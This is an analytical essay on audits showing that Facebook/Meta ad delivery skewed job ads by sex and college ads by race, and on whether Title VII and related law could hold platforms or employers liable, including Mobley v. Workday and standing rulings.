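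Qualifications can support a defense in discrimination cases. A defendant accused of intentional discrimination can answer that it chose people for their experience rather than their sex. A defendant accused of disparate impact can argue that a requirement is a business necessity. Qualifications also determine whom a court should compare. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a district's share of Black teachers should be compared with their share of qualified teachers in the local labor market, not with the racial makeup of the district's pupils. A platform could use the same principle to defend an audience like the one for Dolese's trucking ad, which was 87% men, by arguing that most people with a commercial license are men.

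The pairing is useful to a plaintiff, even though the researchers linked it to the wrong defense. If two jobs draw on the same pool of qualified people, the makeup of that pool cannot explain why their ads reached different audiences. A platform may still have another explanation.

The first step of the argument can also be disputed. Title VII's provision on job advertising forbids notices that indicate a preference, and the text of the Domino's ad indicated none. To challenge who was shown the ad, a plaintiff would probably have to rely on the statute's broader bans on discrimination in recruitment and referral, and it is open to question whom those bans cover.

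### Equal requirements, unequal interest

The jobs in some pairs were more alike than in others. Piotr Sapieżyński, a Northeastern University researcher who worked on the 2019 study but not on this one, told MIT Technology Review that some people could argue that selling cars and selling jewelry take different qualifications. He considered the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible. The engineering jobs fall between these two pairs. Both are software jobs in the same area, but a chipmaker and a streaming service may well want different programming experience, and the proportions of men and women may differ between people with each kind. The delivery jobs are therefore the best of the three pairs for ruling out a qualifications defense.

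Even jobs with identical requirements can attract different people. One driving job might offer fixed evening shifts, while the other offers hours that a parent can fit around school. The researchers cited an NPR story, "Why suburban moms are delivering your groceries", for the makeup of Instacart's workforce. Women who choose that work over pizza delivery may have reasons unrelated to an algorithm.

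Responding publicly to the audit, a Facebook spokesperson said that its system tries "to serve people ads they will be most interested in", and did not claim that men were better qualified to work for Domino's. The pairing does not address this defense. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) write that one of the main causes of skew is that some groups engage with an ad more often than others. They note that where such differences exist, forcing equal delivery makes the system less effective, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

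Suppose an audience contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all licensed to drive. Thirty of the men and 20 of the women would click on the Domino's ad, and for Instacart the numbers are reversed. If the platform showed each ad to exactly the people who would click on it, the Domino's audience would be 60% male and the Instacart audience 40% male. The auditor would measure a gap of 20 points, although the platform had made no mistake about anyone's qualifications or interest. A platform that relied on a crude stereotype could produce the same gap.

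At least one court has accepted a lack of interest as an explanation for a statistical disparity in hiring. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1988), the agency pointed to the small number of women Sears had hired to sell on commission. Sears presented evidence that fewer women wanted those jobs, and a federal appeals court agreed that the agency had been wrong to assume equal interest. Facebook would find this argument harder to make. Sears could use surveys and testimony about what women wanted, but an ad system predicts a woman's interest in a particular job before she has had the chance to consider it. The argument would be even harder to make about the reach experiment, because the advertiser had asked Facebook to show the ad to as many people as possible, not to find the most interested viewers.

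### What three pairs can establish

The audit shows that Facebook's system could deliver ads for similar jobs to different mixes of men and women, and that it did so repeatedly. Three pairs are enough to support that conclusion, but estimating how common the problem was would require a different sample. The employers were chosen because data showed a marked contrast between their workforces, and such data were hard to find. The researchers say that more job categories and repetitions would improve confidence in the results, and that Facebook's system might optimize more heavily for well-paid or scarce jobs.

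The evidence that Facebook reproduces existing workforce patterns is weaker than the nine significant results might suggest, because they come from only three pairs of employers. Repeating a pair on a new audience checks whether the result was peculiar to the first audience, but it doesn't test the explanation on new employers. If the direction of each gap had nothing to do with the workforce, all three pairs would still match the prediction one time in eight. Other evidence, including what Ali and colleagues found about stereotyped images, makes the explanation more plausible than that figure alone would. The explanation could be right even if the system had no data on who works at Domino's.

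A difference between two ads also doesn't reveal which one was skewed. Suppose women made up half of the qualified people online. If the Domino's audience was 40% women and the Instacart audience 50%, women lost chances to see the Domino's ad. If the shares were 50% and 60%, men lost chances to see the Instacart ad. The auditor would measure the same ten-point gap in both cases. A plaintiff has to show harm to a particular group over a particular job, so a woman who complained about the Domino's ad would need Facebook's records of who was online and eligible.

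The study covered only sex, which the researchers had to treat as binary because it was binary in the voter records. They believe the method would work for race and age if an auditor could find employers whose workforces differ in those respects. They also did not test ads aimed at people in a particular profession, as many real job ads are, because their audience data were too limited.

### Later audits

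The results describe Facebook's ad system as it was in February 2021. Meta has since extended its Variance Reduction System, which is meant to narrow demographic gaps in delivery, to employment ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran ads under the employment label and found that their audiences stayed racially skewed. The ads were for a hair product, chosen because the researchers expected it to skew toward Black women, so the experiment tested how Meta treats the employment category, not how it delivers ads for actual jobs. In discussing the earlier audits, the researchers still say only that such skew "may be" unlawful.

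Other researchers have studied different companies and products. Wu's Princeton student thesis, *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements* (2025), examined job ads on Google. Corpus and Koenecke found that Google consistently showed a state government's ads for small-business support to more users it had labeled male, but those were not job ads. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, examined the tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, which is separate from LinkedIn's ad system. None of these studies repeated the 2021 ad pairs on Facebook, so they do not show whether the gaps between Domino's and Instacart, or between Nvidia and Netflix, remained after Meta's changes.

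## The 2024 audit of college ads on Meta

In 2023, Meta began adjusting its delivery system to narrow demographic gaps, but only for housing, employment and credit ads. Imana and colleagues chose higher education to test whether ads for other important opportunities still reached skewed audiences. From April 2023 to April 2024, they ran pairs of ads for real colleges, one private and one public in each pair, and compared the percentage of each ad's viewers who were Black.

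### Why the researchers chose colleges

For-profit colleges are businesses that can pay out their profits to owners or shareholders. In federal data for 2022, Black students made up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Critics have long accused the industry of seeking out Black students. *Worse Off Than When They Enrolled* (Body, 2019) described criticism of colleges that target particular racial groups and leave students with heavy loans. The National Consumer Law Center (2019) wrote that for-profit schools had been "especially aggressive in recruiting students of color".

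If Meta's models had learned from this history, a college that once aimed its ads at Black users could now target everyone equally and still reach a disproportionately Black audience. The researchers could test for this effect. Education is also among Meta's top eight categories of advertiser.

### Matching the colleges

The job audit had paired employers whose jobs required the same qualifications. For colleges, the researchers looked for pairs that a similar range of people could get into and attend. They made two shortlists of four-year colleges, one of for-profit colleges whose enrollment leaned Black and one of public colleges whose enrollment leaned white. They kept only colleges that admitted about half of their applicants or more and offered part-time online degrees, so that academic preparation and distance from campus would matter little. Each college also needed at least 5,000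 students, an active page on Meta and current ad campaigns, so that Meta would have enough data about it.

Only three for-profit and nine public colleges met all these conditions. The researchers sorted each list by the gap between Black and white enrollment and matched colleges by rank.

| For-profit college | Black students | Admission rate | Public college | Black students | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
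| Strayer | 79% | 100% | Colorado State | 7% | 98% |
| American InterContinental | 29% | 100% | Fort Hays State | 2% | 91% |
| Monroe | 42% | 49% | Arizona State | 7% | 73% |

Both colleges in a pair are therefore easy to get into and available online. The researchers did not match them on tuition, degree subjects or reputation. They acknowledge that the colleges may differ in academic ranking, but argue that a fair system would still deliver both ads to similar shares of each racial group.

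Each audience consisted of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, drawn at random from North Carolina's records. The researchers used equal numbers to avoid discriminating in their own advertising, though their method doesn't require it. As in the earlier audits, they inferred each viewer's race from location and repeated each test with the regions swapped. Each ad reached at least 1,500 people.

The 2024 audit used Meta's traffic objective, which advertisers choose when they want the system to bring people to their website. The audit did not repeat the job audit's test of the reach objective, so Meta can still argue that it was following the advertiser's instructions.

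### Neutral ads and the colleges' own ads

In the first experiment, every ad showed a campus or a logo, with no faces, and used the same headline inviting people to enroll in an online degree. Only the college's name, its picture and the linked website differed. In the second, the researchers used ads that the colleges had run. They noted the apparent race of the people pictured in each college's ads in Meta's public ad library, then picked one ad per college showing a person of the race that appeared most often. That person was Black for all three for-profit colleges and white for all three public colleges.

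The table gives the published results of Imana et al. (2024). Each number is the Black share of the for-profit ad's audience minus the Black share of the public ad's audience, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the original audience and the second for the audience with the regions swapped.

| Pair | Neutral ads | Colleges' own ads |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6, 7 | 10, 11 |
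| American InterContinental and Fort Hays | 3, 2 | 12, 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4, 5 | 9, 12 |

With neutral ads, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black people in all six runs, and the gap was statistically significant in five. In one run for the Strayer pair, 54.00% of the people who saw Strayer's ad were Black, compared with 46.61% for Colorado State's, according to the Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025). The gap that was not significant was two points, in a run for the American InterContinental pair. Averaging that pair's two runs to cancel the effect of location gives a gap of about 2.7 points and a Z of about 2.4, which is evidence of a small skew.

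With the colleges' own ads, all six gaps were significant and wider than with neutral ads. In one run, Black users made up 54.56% of the audience for the ad from American InterContinental, a for-profit college, and 42.35% of the audience for the ad from Fort Hays, a public one.

The researchers suggest that the American InterContinental pair had the smallest gap with neutral ads because its two student bodies differed least in racial makeup. But the same pair had the widest gaps with the colleges' own ads. At least for this pair, the content of the ads evidently influenced delivery more than the college's name and enrollment did.

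The researchers conclude that Meta's system amplifies cues in the ads that colleges choose. Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the face, because the colleges' own ads also differed in wording and design. The neutral and realistic ads also ran at different times. The Equal Rights Center describes a 2022 study that did isolate the face, in which Northeastern University researchers changed only the person pictured and targeted equal numbers of Black and white users. Ads picturing Black people went to Black users more often than ads picturing white people did, whether the pictures were stock photos, computer-generated faces or part of real job ads. The Justice Department reported a similar pattern in housing ads, where white users were less likely to receive an ad showing a Black family than an otherwise identical ad showing a white family.

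This complicates the question of responsibility because the college picks the photograph, so Meta can say that part of the wider gap comes from the advertiser's choice. But a college that pictures a Black student, or a public college that pictures a white one, has not asked Meta to show the ad to fewer people of the other race.

### Colleges with past legal trouble

For the third experiment, the researchers used a 2018 list of law enforcement actions against colleges, compiled by the nonprofit Veterans Education Success. They chose the three private universities on it with the most students, DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, and paired them with the same three public colleges. They wanted to know whether delivery would be skewed even if these schools had since changed their marketing. They ran only ads that the schools had used.

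The private college's ad again reached an audience with a larger share of Black users in all six runs. The gap was significant in both runs for two of the pairs and in neither run for the third. For DeVry and Colorado State, the gap was about eight percentage points in both runs. In one of them, 52.56% of the audience for DeVry's ad was Black, compared with 44.26% for Colorado State's.

It is unclear which pair had no significant gap. In the results figure, the researchers attribute gaps of one and two points to Keiser and Arizona State, but the pair number beside those results belongs to Grand Canyon and Fort Hays in their table of colleges. Anyone citing the audit against a particular college should check the researchers' published data.

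Keiser also fits poorly in a comparison of for-profit and public colleges because the nonprofit Everglades College bought it in 2011, according to Veterans Education Success (2020). Imana and colleagues at first described all three schools as for-profit colleges with predatory marketing practices. They later revised the paper to call the schools private schools with "prior legal scrutiny" and to note Keiser's change of status. The colleges in the first two experiments were not free of such scrutiny either. A document submitted to the Maryland General Assembly lists American InterContinental's parent company among the for-profit operators that had recently faced enforcement actions.

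### Repeating the test across two states

In an appendix, the researchers report a second version of the first two experiments, with Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, and then with the states swapped. With neutral ads, the gap was significant in four of six runs. The two exceptions were both runs of the American InterContinental pair, with gaps of 2 points and 1 point. With the colleges' own ads, all six gaps were significant and ranged from 7 to 17 points.

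The racial makeup of some ads' audiences changed a lot when the researchers swapped the states. American InterContinental's ad reached an audience that was about 52% Black in one version and 70% Black in the other. The researchers suspect this is because people in the two states use the platform differently, but only Meta has the data to confirm it. An auditor who had run that ad alone could have reported almost no skew or a severe one, depending on which state supplied the Black voters. The gap between this ad and Fort Hays's was steadier, at 12 and 17 percentage points, because the difference between the states affected both ads.

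In all 30 runs across the experiments, the private college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users than the other ad did, and the gap was statistically significant in 25. Chance is very unlikely to have produced this pattern.

### The argument for liability

For colleges, the researchers relied on disparate impact, whereas in the job audit they had tried to rule out a defense based on qualifications. They point out that laws against racial discrimination in education, such as Title VI and the D.C. Human Rights Act, may apply to ad platforms. They argue that a plaintiff can bring a disparate-impact claim if the outcome differs significantly by race, whatever the cause. The burden then shifts to Meta, which would have to justify the source of the difference or change its algorithms.

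The researchers state their factual conclusion more firmly than they did in 2021, writing that Meta's platform "racially discriminates in the delivery of education ads". They are still careful about the law, saying only that Meta "may be liable".

Asking Meta for the explanation is practical because only Meta has the users' histories and the models' predictions. But the argument omits that a plaintiff first needs a statute that allows the claim. Private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so the D.C. act is a better fit. A court could also decide that the three-point gap for American InterContinental's neutral ad, though statistically significant, was too small to matter.

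### Could the colleges themselves explain the gap?

The researchers acknowledge that choosing colleges by the race of their students may introduce other differences. Prospective students may have relatives who attended one of the colleges, or may know its name better. To reduce these differences, the researchers avoided elite colleges, where family ties count most in admissions, and advertised to large random samples of voters in states not tied to the colleges' locations. They add that they can control for only some of these differences while platforms give auditors no special access.

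A random sample does not remove racial differences in familiarity with a college. If 30% of Black voters and 15% of white voters in North Carolina had heard of Strayer, a random sample would contain about the same proportions, and Black users might well click on Strayer's ad more often. Meta could then show them the ad more often because it had accurately predicted those clicks. But Strayer might be better known among Black voters because earlier marketing targeted them, in which case Meta's system would extend the effects of that marketing. The researchers designed the audit to detect this, though Meta would call it relevance.

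Korolova rejected the relevance defense in an interview with The Intercept (2024). She said an outsider cannot tell whether the algorithm has found a person's true preference, is "merely reproducing biases in historical data", or is maximizing clicks that have little to do with what people intend to do. She argued that Facebook should have to prove that real preferences explain the skew. It is reasonable to put that burden on Facebook, but the same uncertainty means the audit cannot rule out preferences as the explanation.

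Korolova also made a moral argument that would hold even if the predictions were accurate. She said society considers some kinds of advertising so important that "one should not let historical trends or preferences propagate into future ...". Her example was housing, where it is illegal to withhold ads for homes in white neighborhoods from Black buyers, regardless of the neighborhoods' history. In a statement to The Intercept, Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts did not dispute the measurements. He called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said Meta was building technology to make further progress.

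Some evidence suggests that for-profit and public colleges compete for the same people. Cellini (2021), in *For-Profit Colleges in the United States*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found that students substitute between them to a substantial degree. For example, when the federal government sanctioned more than 1,000 for-profit colleges in the 1990s, enrollment at nearby public colleges rose by almost as much as for-profit enrollment fell. This makes it harder to argue that the two kinds of college appeal to separate groups. But the research is mostly about local community colleges, while the audit used ads for four-year colleges with online degrees.

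### Pairs chosen to provoke skew

The researchers openly looked for colleges likely to produce a gap, for the same reason that they had chosen employers with contrasting workforces. A critic could object to this, but the researchers had little room to pick favorable examples among for-profit colleges, since only three met their conditions. Like the job audit, this audit can show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and all 30 runs involved only six private colleges and three public ones.

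Real campaigns may also be delivered differently from a one-day, $50 ad. Colleges run many ads for months, choose their own targeting, and may ask for applications instead of website visits. The researchers note that for-profit colleges typically spend more than $4,000 on marketing per student recruited. With more money and time, Meta's system would have more responses to learn from, which could widen or narrow the gap. In their conference slides, Imana and colleagues describe a trade-off between the neutral ads, which give a fairer comparison, and the colleges' own ads, which give a more realistic one. The gap appeared with both, which supports the finding, but neither reproduces a college's whole campaign.

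The Equal Rights Center is suing on behalf of Black users in the District of Columbia, while the researchers advertised to voters in North Carolina and Florida. Meta has given no sign that its system works differently in the District, but a court may want figures for Black users there.

### Steering toward a worse offer

In the job audit, the possible harm was that a woman who never saw the Domino's ad lost a chance to apply. Nobody suggested that seeing the Instacart ad had hurt her. In the complaint about college ads, the Equal Rights Center alleges that Black users both lose information about public colleges and receive information about for-profit colleges instead. A Black user could see as many college ads as a white user and still be worse off, because the ads are for worse colleges. The Center also alleges that this steering stigmatizes Black users by treating them as less able and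 less deserving of the same opportunities.

The job audit did not establish which ad in a pair had the skewed audience, so it could not show whether women or men had lost out. That question matters less for colleges, because Black users are harmed either way, provided that the for-profit college is the worse choice. Meta would have either steered them toward the worse offer by showing Strayer's ad to too many of them, or kept the better offer from them by showing Colorado State's ad to too few.

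The evidence suggests that, on average, students do worse at for-profit colleges. Cellini found twelve studies of for-profit students' later earnings, which were consistently lower than those of students elsewhere or at best similar. Most of these studies compared similar students, which matters because for-profit students tend to be poorer and older. *Student debt and default* (Armona, Chakrabarti and Lovenheim, 2022) compared for-profit colleges with similarly selective public ones, as the audit did, and found that for-profit students borrow more and are more likely to default. An earlier version of the study, summarized in NASFAA's *Attending a For-Profit College During Economic Downturn Might Be a Bad Idea*, found that students at four-year for-profit colleges took on over $3,300 more in loans, were 11 percentage points more likely to default and were 11 points less likely to have a job.

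The results may be even worse for online courses, which the audit advertised. In a separate study, Cellini and Turner found that earnings and employment were particularly poor at for-profit colleges that taught mostly online, although they studied certificates rather than degrees.

There is less evidence about Black students specifically. In a 2026 report, the Institute for College Access and Success, a nonprofit, found that 91% of Black students in for-profit bachelor's programs took on debt, compared with 81% in public ones, according to The EDU Ledger. Open Campus reported that most of the 12 Black graduates in the report's focus groups said they would not choose their for-profit college again, but that sample is too small to generalize from. Lydia Franz, the lead author, wrote the report with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the Equal Rights Center in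 its case against Meta.

These are industry-wide averages, and they don't establish that Monroe is a worse choice than Arizona State for a particular student. Strayer's ad also competes with many ads besides Colorado State's, so a Black user who saw Strayer's ad would not necessarily have seen Colorado State's otherwise. Meta's auction records could show how often one college's ad displaced another's, but neither those records nor the audit can show how often people who saw the winning ad went on to enroll.

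## Whether Title VII covers ad platforms, employers and people not shown an ad

Title VII does not mention advertising platforms, and no reported court decision holds one liable under it for skewed ad delivery. A plaintiff using the audits against Facebook would have to show that the company falls into a category the statute covers, such as employers or employment agencies. The plaintiff would also have to show that a woman who never saw the Domino's ad can sue over it.

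### Platforms as employment agencies

Under Title VII, an employment agency is a business that regularly undertakes to "procure" workers or job opportunities, according to the statutory definition quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). An employment agency may not refuse to refer people for jobs, or classify them, because of their sex or race.

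In *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the plaintiff's lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi (2022), argued that Facebook meets this definition because it identifies users who are looking for work and lets employers aim ads at them. On one day in November 2022, more than 34,000 active job ads on the site contained the word "hiring". That is good evidence that Facebook regularly handles job ads, but weaker evidence that it undertakes to procure workers, because it sells much the same service to shoe retailers and does not promise anyone a hire. LinkedIn would fit the definition more easily because it runs a job board and sells tools for recruiters.

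The closest precedents concern newspapers. Into the early 1970s, many papers printed help-wanted ads in separate "Male" and "Female" columns. In *Morrow v. Mississippi Publishers Corp.* (1972), a federal trial court held that a newspaper could be liable as an employment agency if it actively sorted ads this way. Similarly, under the EEOC's compliance manual, a newspaper that does not control or classify the ads is not an employment agency. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi argued that Facebook can be treated as an employment agency under this distinction because its algorithm picks the audience for every ad. They added that women in the 1960s could still read the men's column, unlike women today who are never shown an ad on Facebook.

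But in *Brush v. San Francisco Newspaper Printing Co.* (1970), another federal trial court held that a newspaper with separate columns was not an employment agency, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed. Meta and LinkedIn both have their headquarters in California. A court there could distinguish *Brush* because a newspaper sends every reader the same pages, but it would have to do so before it could consider the audits.

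The law professor Pauline Kim makes the broadest case in legal scholarship for covering platforms in *Manipulating Opportunity* (2020). Kim describes platforms as "key intermediaries" in the markets for jobs, housing and financial services, and argues that they may be liable under Title VII when their predictions distribute job opportunities in discriminatory ways. This description closely resembles the second half of the statutory definition, procuring opportunities for workers. The objection is that Congress regulated a type of business, and influence over the job market does not by itself make Facebook that type of business. Because plaintiffs struggle to detect and prove this kind of discrimination, Kim also doubts that lawsuits after the fact would work well and prefers regulatory oversight of the algorithms.

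### Platforms as agents of the employer

Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent of such a person". The leading case on how those words apply to algorithms is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. Every one rejected him, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

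Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed and dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims. She again rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, as Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains, but accepted that it could be an agent of employers. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the traditional hiring function of rejecting applicants to Workday, and that its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process". By contrast, a company that sold a spreadsheet program would not become an agent just because an employer used the program to filter out everyone over 40.

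An ad platform's position under these two categories is the reverse of Workday's. Workday screened people who had already applied, so it was hard to say that it procured them. Facebook brings openings to people who have not applied, which is closer to an employment agency's work. But Facebook does not reject anyone. A woman who never saw the Domino's ad could still find the opening on the company's website and apply.

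A plaintiff could answer that deciding who hears about a job is also a traditional hiring function. Employers used to make that decision by choosing where to advertise, but on Facebook they hand part of it to the platform. Chang argues that liability should depend on who holds the power to decide, so a vendor would be an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations. An employer that advertises on Facebook cannot override the platform's delivery decisions.

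That lack of control also counts against the theory. Under the common law, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Chang argues that Workday's customers keep enough control because they can reconfigure its features, audit its output and overrule individual results. An advertiser can stop an ad or change its objective, but it cannot tell Facebook to show the ad to Anna instead of Mark. Facebook also runs an auction among competing advertisers, partly for its own benefit. The reach experiment in the 2021 audit both helps and hurts the plaintiff. If Facebook skewed an ad when the advertiser asked only for reach, the skew is easier to attribute to Facebook but harder to describe as something Facebook did on the advertiser's behalf.

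Workday also objects more generally, citing *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII. The court read "agent" as making employers liable for the people who act for them. On that reading, plaintiffs could not sue the agent as well. Lin distinguished the case because the Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, a concern that does not apply to a large software company. Chang adds that the agent theory rests on the statute's text and the common law, so it does not depend on the guidance about AI in hiring that the EEOC withdrew in January 2025. Both points are persuasive, but no appeals court has yet ruled on the theory in *Mobley*.

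Mobley also called Workday an "indirect employer", but Lin did not need to decide whether it was one. This theory goes back to *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), in which a federal appeals court let a male private nurse sue a hospital that had kept him from female patients, even though the patients, not the hospital, would have employed him. The hospital interfered more directly than a platform that withholds a job ad does, because the nurse had no other way to reach those patients.

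### Where *Mobley* stands

The case has grown a great deal but has not reached a verdict. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 from across the country to join the age claim as a group. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as HR Dive reported. Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June Lin mostly refused to dismiss newer claims under California law and the federal disability law, including one that the software uses gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications.

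On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It argues that for most people in the group "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data lacked it. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features or the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

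Even a complete victory for Mobley would not settle whether showing ads is a hiring function. California's October 2025 employment regulations go further. They define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system, and they list directing job ads to targeted groups as an example of what such a system can do. Many states also forbid aiding and abetting an employer's discrimination, which Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi also accused Facebook of doing. An aiding-and-abetting claim requires that the employer broke the law, which is hard to show when the employer targeted everyone. Mobley's own aiding-and-abetting claim under California law failed in 2024.

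### Whether a neutral ad can "indicate" a preference

Section 704(b) of Title VII makes it unlawful "to print or publish or cause to be printed or published" a job ad "indicating any preference, limitation, specification, or discrimination" based on sex, race or another protected characteristic. The section binds only the kinds of organization that the rest of Title VII covers, so a plaintiff suing Facebook for publishing such an ad would still have to prove that Facebook is one of them. The Fair Housing Act has a similar ban without this limit, which is one reason plaintiffs and the government have found it easier to apply housing law to platforms.

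The word "indicating" is a further obstacle. The text of the Domino's ad is neutral, so a man who sees it gets no sign that Domino's prefers men, and neither does a woman who never sees it. In the 1960s, by contrast, every reader could see from the printed column headings which sex the employer wanted.

Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi reply that an ad can indicate a preference through its distribution as well as its words. Their best support comes from housing law. In *United States v. Real Estate One* (1977), a federal court found illegal steering where a company had advertised homes in newspapers read mainly by one racial group, without balancing ads in papers read by another. In 2018 the Justice Department took the same view of targeted housing ads on Facebook, writing that a violation "can occur through the choice of who receives an ad". Because courts often interpret the housing and employment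 statutes alike, the lawyers argue that the principle also applies to job ads.

In these examples, the advertiser chose an audience, which reveals something about whom it wants. An employer that selects all adults has made no such choice. If Facebook's system used sex itself, or a close proxy for it, to send the ad to men, a court might see the algorithm as a modern version of the "Male" column. If the system only predicted clicks from many kinds of behavior, the result is an unequal effect, and it is hard to say in ordinary English that the ad indicated a preference. The audits cannot show which of these happened.

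In *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (also titled *Discrimination in Online Personalization*), Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) studied how this ban applies to online job ads. Imana and colleagues built on their legal analysis in 2021. Datta and colleagues noted that several parties can contribute to a discriminatory result, and they treated Title VII's reach over ad platforms as uncertain. They argued more firmly that Section 230 might not protect Google from claims over skew that its algorithms alone had produced. But a plaintiff who defeats a Section 230 defense still needs a statute that covers the defendant.

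The bans on refusing to refer people and on classifying them therefore fit skewed delivery better than § 704(b) does, because they concern what happens to the person, regardless of what the ad communicates.

### Employers that targeted everyone

Title VII covers employers more clearly than other possible defendants, but they are often the hardest to blame for skewed ad delivery. In 2022, the lawyers Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi found a Facebook ad for an engineering job at the Portland Bureau of Transportation, a city agency in Oregon, that only users aged 25 to 54 could see. According to them, Facebook then showed it to an audience that was 85% men. If the agency set the age limit, it chose to exclude older people, but there is no sign that it asked Facebook to target men.

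A plaintiff seeking to hold an employer liable for a skew it did not request would probably bring a disparate-impact claim challenging the decision to recruit through the platform. Courts have faced a similar problem with word-of-mouth recruiting, in which workers tell friends about openings and new hires resemble current workers. In *Barnett v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1975), a federal appeals court condemned the practice because it tended to keep a white workforce white. In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (1991), another appeals court refused to hold an employer responsible when it had only waited for applicants and had not encouraged the referrals. Buying an ad and picking an objective is more active than waiting, so *Chicago Miniature* would not fully protect an advertiser. An employer that also used job boards, radio and local colleges could argue that the Facebook ad had little effect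 on its applicant pool.

Another difficulty is that the statute forbids an employer to limit or classify "employees or applicants for employment" in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities, and a woman who has never heard of the opening is not yet an applicant. The Supreme Court softened this requirement in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), allowing relief for people who had not applied because they knew the company's discrimination made it pointless. Someone who never knew of the job did not decide against applying, though a court might think her position worse than that of someone who did.

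Knowing about the audits would not automatically make an employer liable. Disparate impact does not depend on what the employer knew, and disparate treatment requires more than knowledge. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a course "because of" its effect on a group and not merely "in spite of" it. Under that test, an employer that reads about the Domino's and Instacart ads and keeps advertising because Facebook is cheap does not intend to discriminate, but one that keeps advertising because it likes getting mostly male applicants does.

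The employer's own reports from the platform would be stronger evidence than a published study. The 2021 audit covered three pairs of jobs, which may not resemble the employer's. Facebook's report on an ad could show the employer that 94% of the people who saw it were men. If the employer could cheaply correct this with a second campaign and chose not to, a plaintiff could use that choice as evidence of intent or to support a disparate-impact claim. No reported decision deals with an employer in this position.

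Plaintiffs who argue that the platform is the employer's agent may also increase the employer's risk of liability, because a company can be responsible for what its agents do for it. An employer sued on that basis would have a strong reason to help prove that Facebook was acting for itself.

### Suing over an ad one never saw

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete, personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Housing groups have long met this requirement with testers, people who pose as customers to see how a business treats them. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue after a company's employees falsely told her that no apartments were available. She had no plan to rent one, but the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information, and the company had violated that right.

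Title VII has no equivalent right to information about jobs. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the Seventh Circuit nonetheless held that people who applied for a job only as testers could sue under Title VII. Unlike those testers, who applied in person, Facebook users do not ask to see job ads and seldom learn that they missed one.

*Opiotennione v. Bozzuto* shows how serious that problem is. Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., sued property managers that had limited their Facebook apartment ads to people aged 50 or younger. She sued under local housing and consumer laws, but a Title VII claim in federal court must meet the same standing requirement. On March 4, 2025, the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, unanimously upheld the dismissal of her case. The judges decided only that she had no standing, not whether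 the ads were lawful, so the headline of Bloomberg Law's report, *Property Managers Not Liable for Age-Targeted Ads on Facebook* (2025), overstates the ruling.

Judge Rushing, writing for the court in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), gave several reasons why Opiotennione lacked standing. Opiotennione had not asked the companies for anything and had been "passively waiting for advertisements to appear". The same information was publicly available on the companies' websites. She argued that losing an equal chance to receive the ads was itself an injury, but the court answered that this theory would give standing to everyone over 50. The court also found it speculative that she would have received the ads without the age limit, because the companies had used other targeting criteria and Facebook's algorithm, not the companies, chose who in the audience saw them.

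Rushing contrasted her case with *Havens* and with *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision. In *Vargas*, the plaintiff and a friend of a different race searched Facebook's marketplace for housing at the same time, using the same criteria. The friend received ads that the plaintiff did not. The Ninth Circuit found this enough to allege that Facebook had discriminated against the plaintiff personally.

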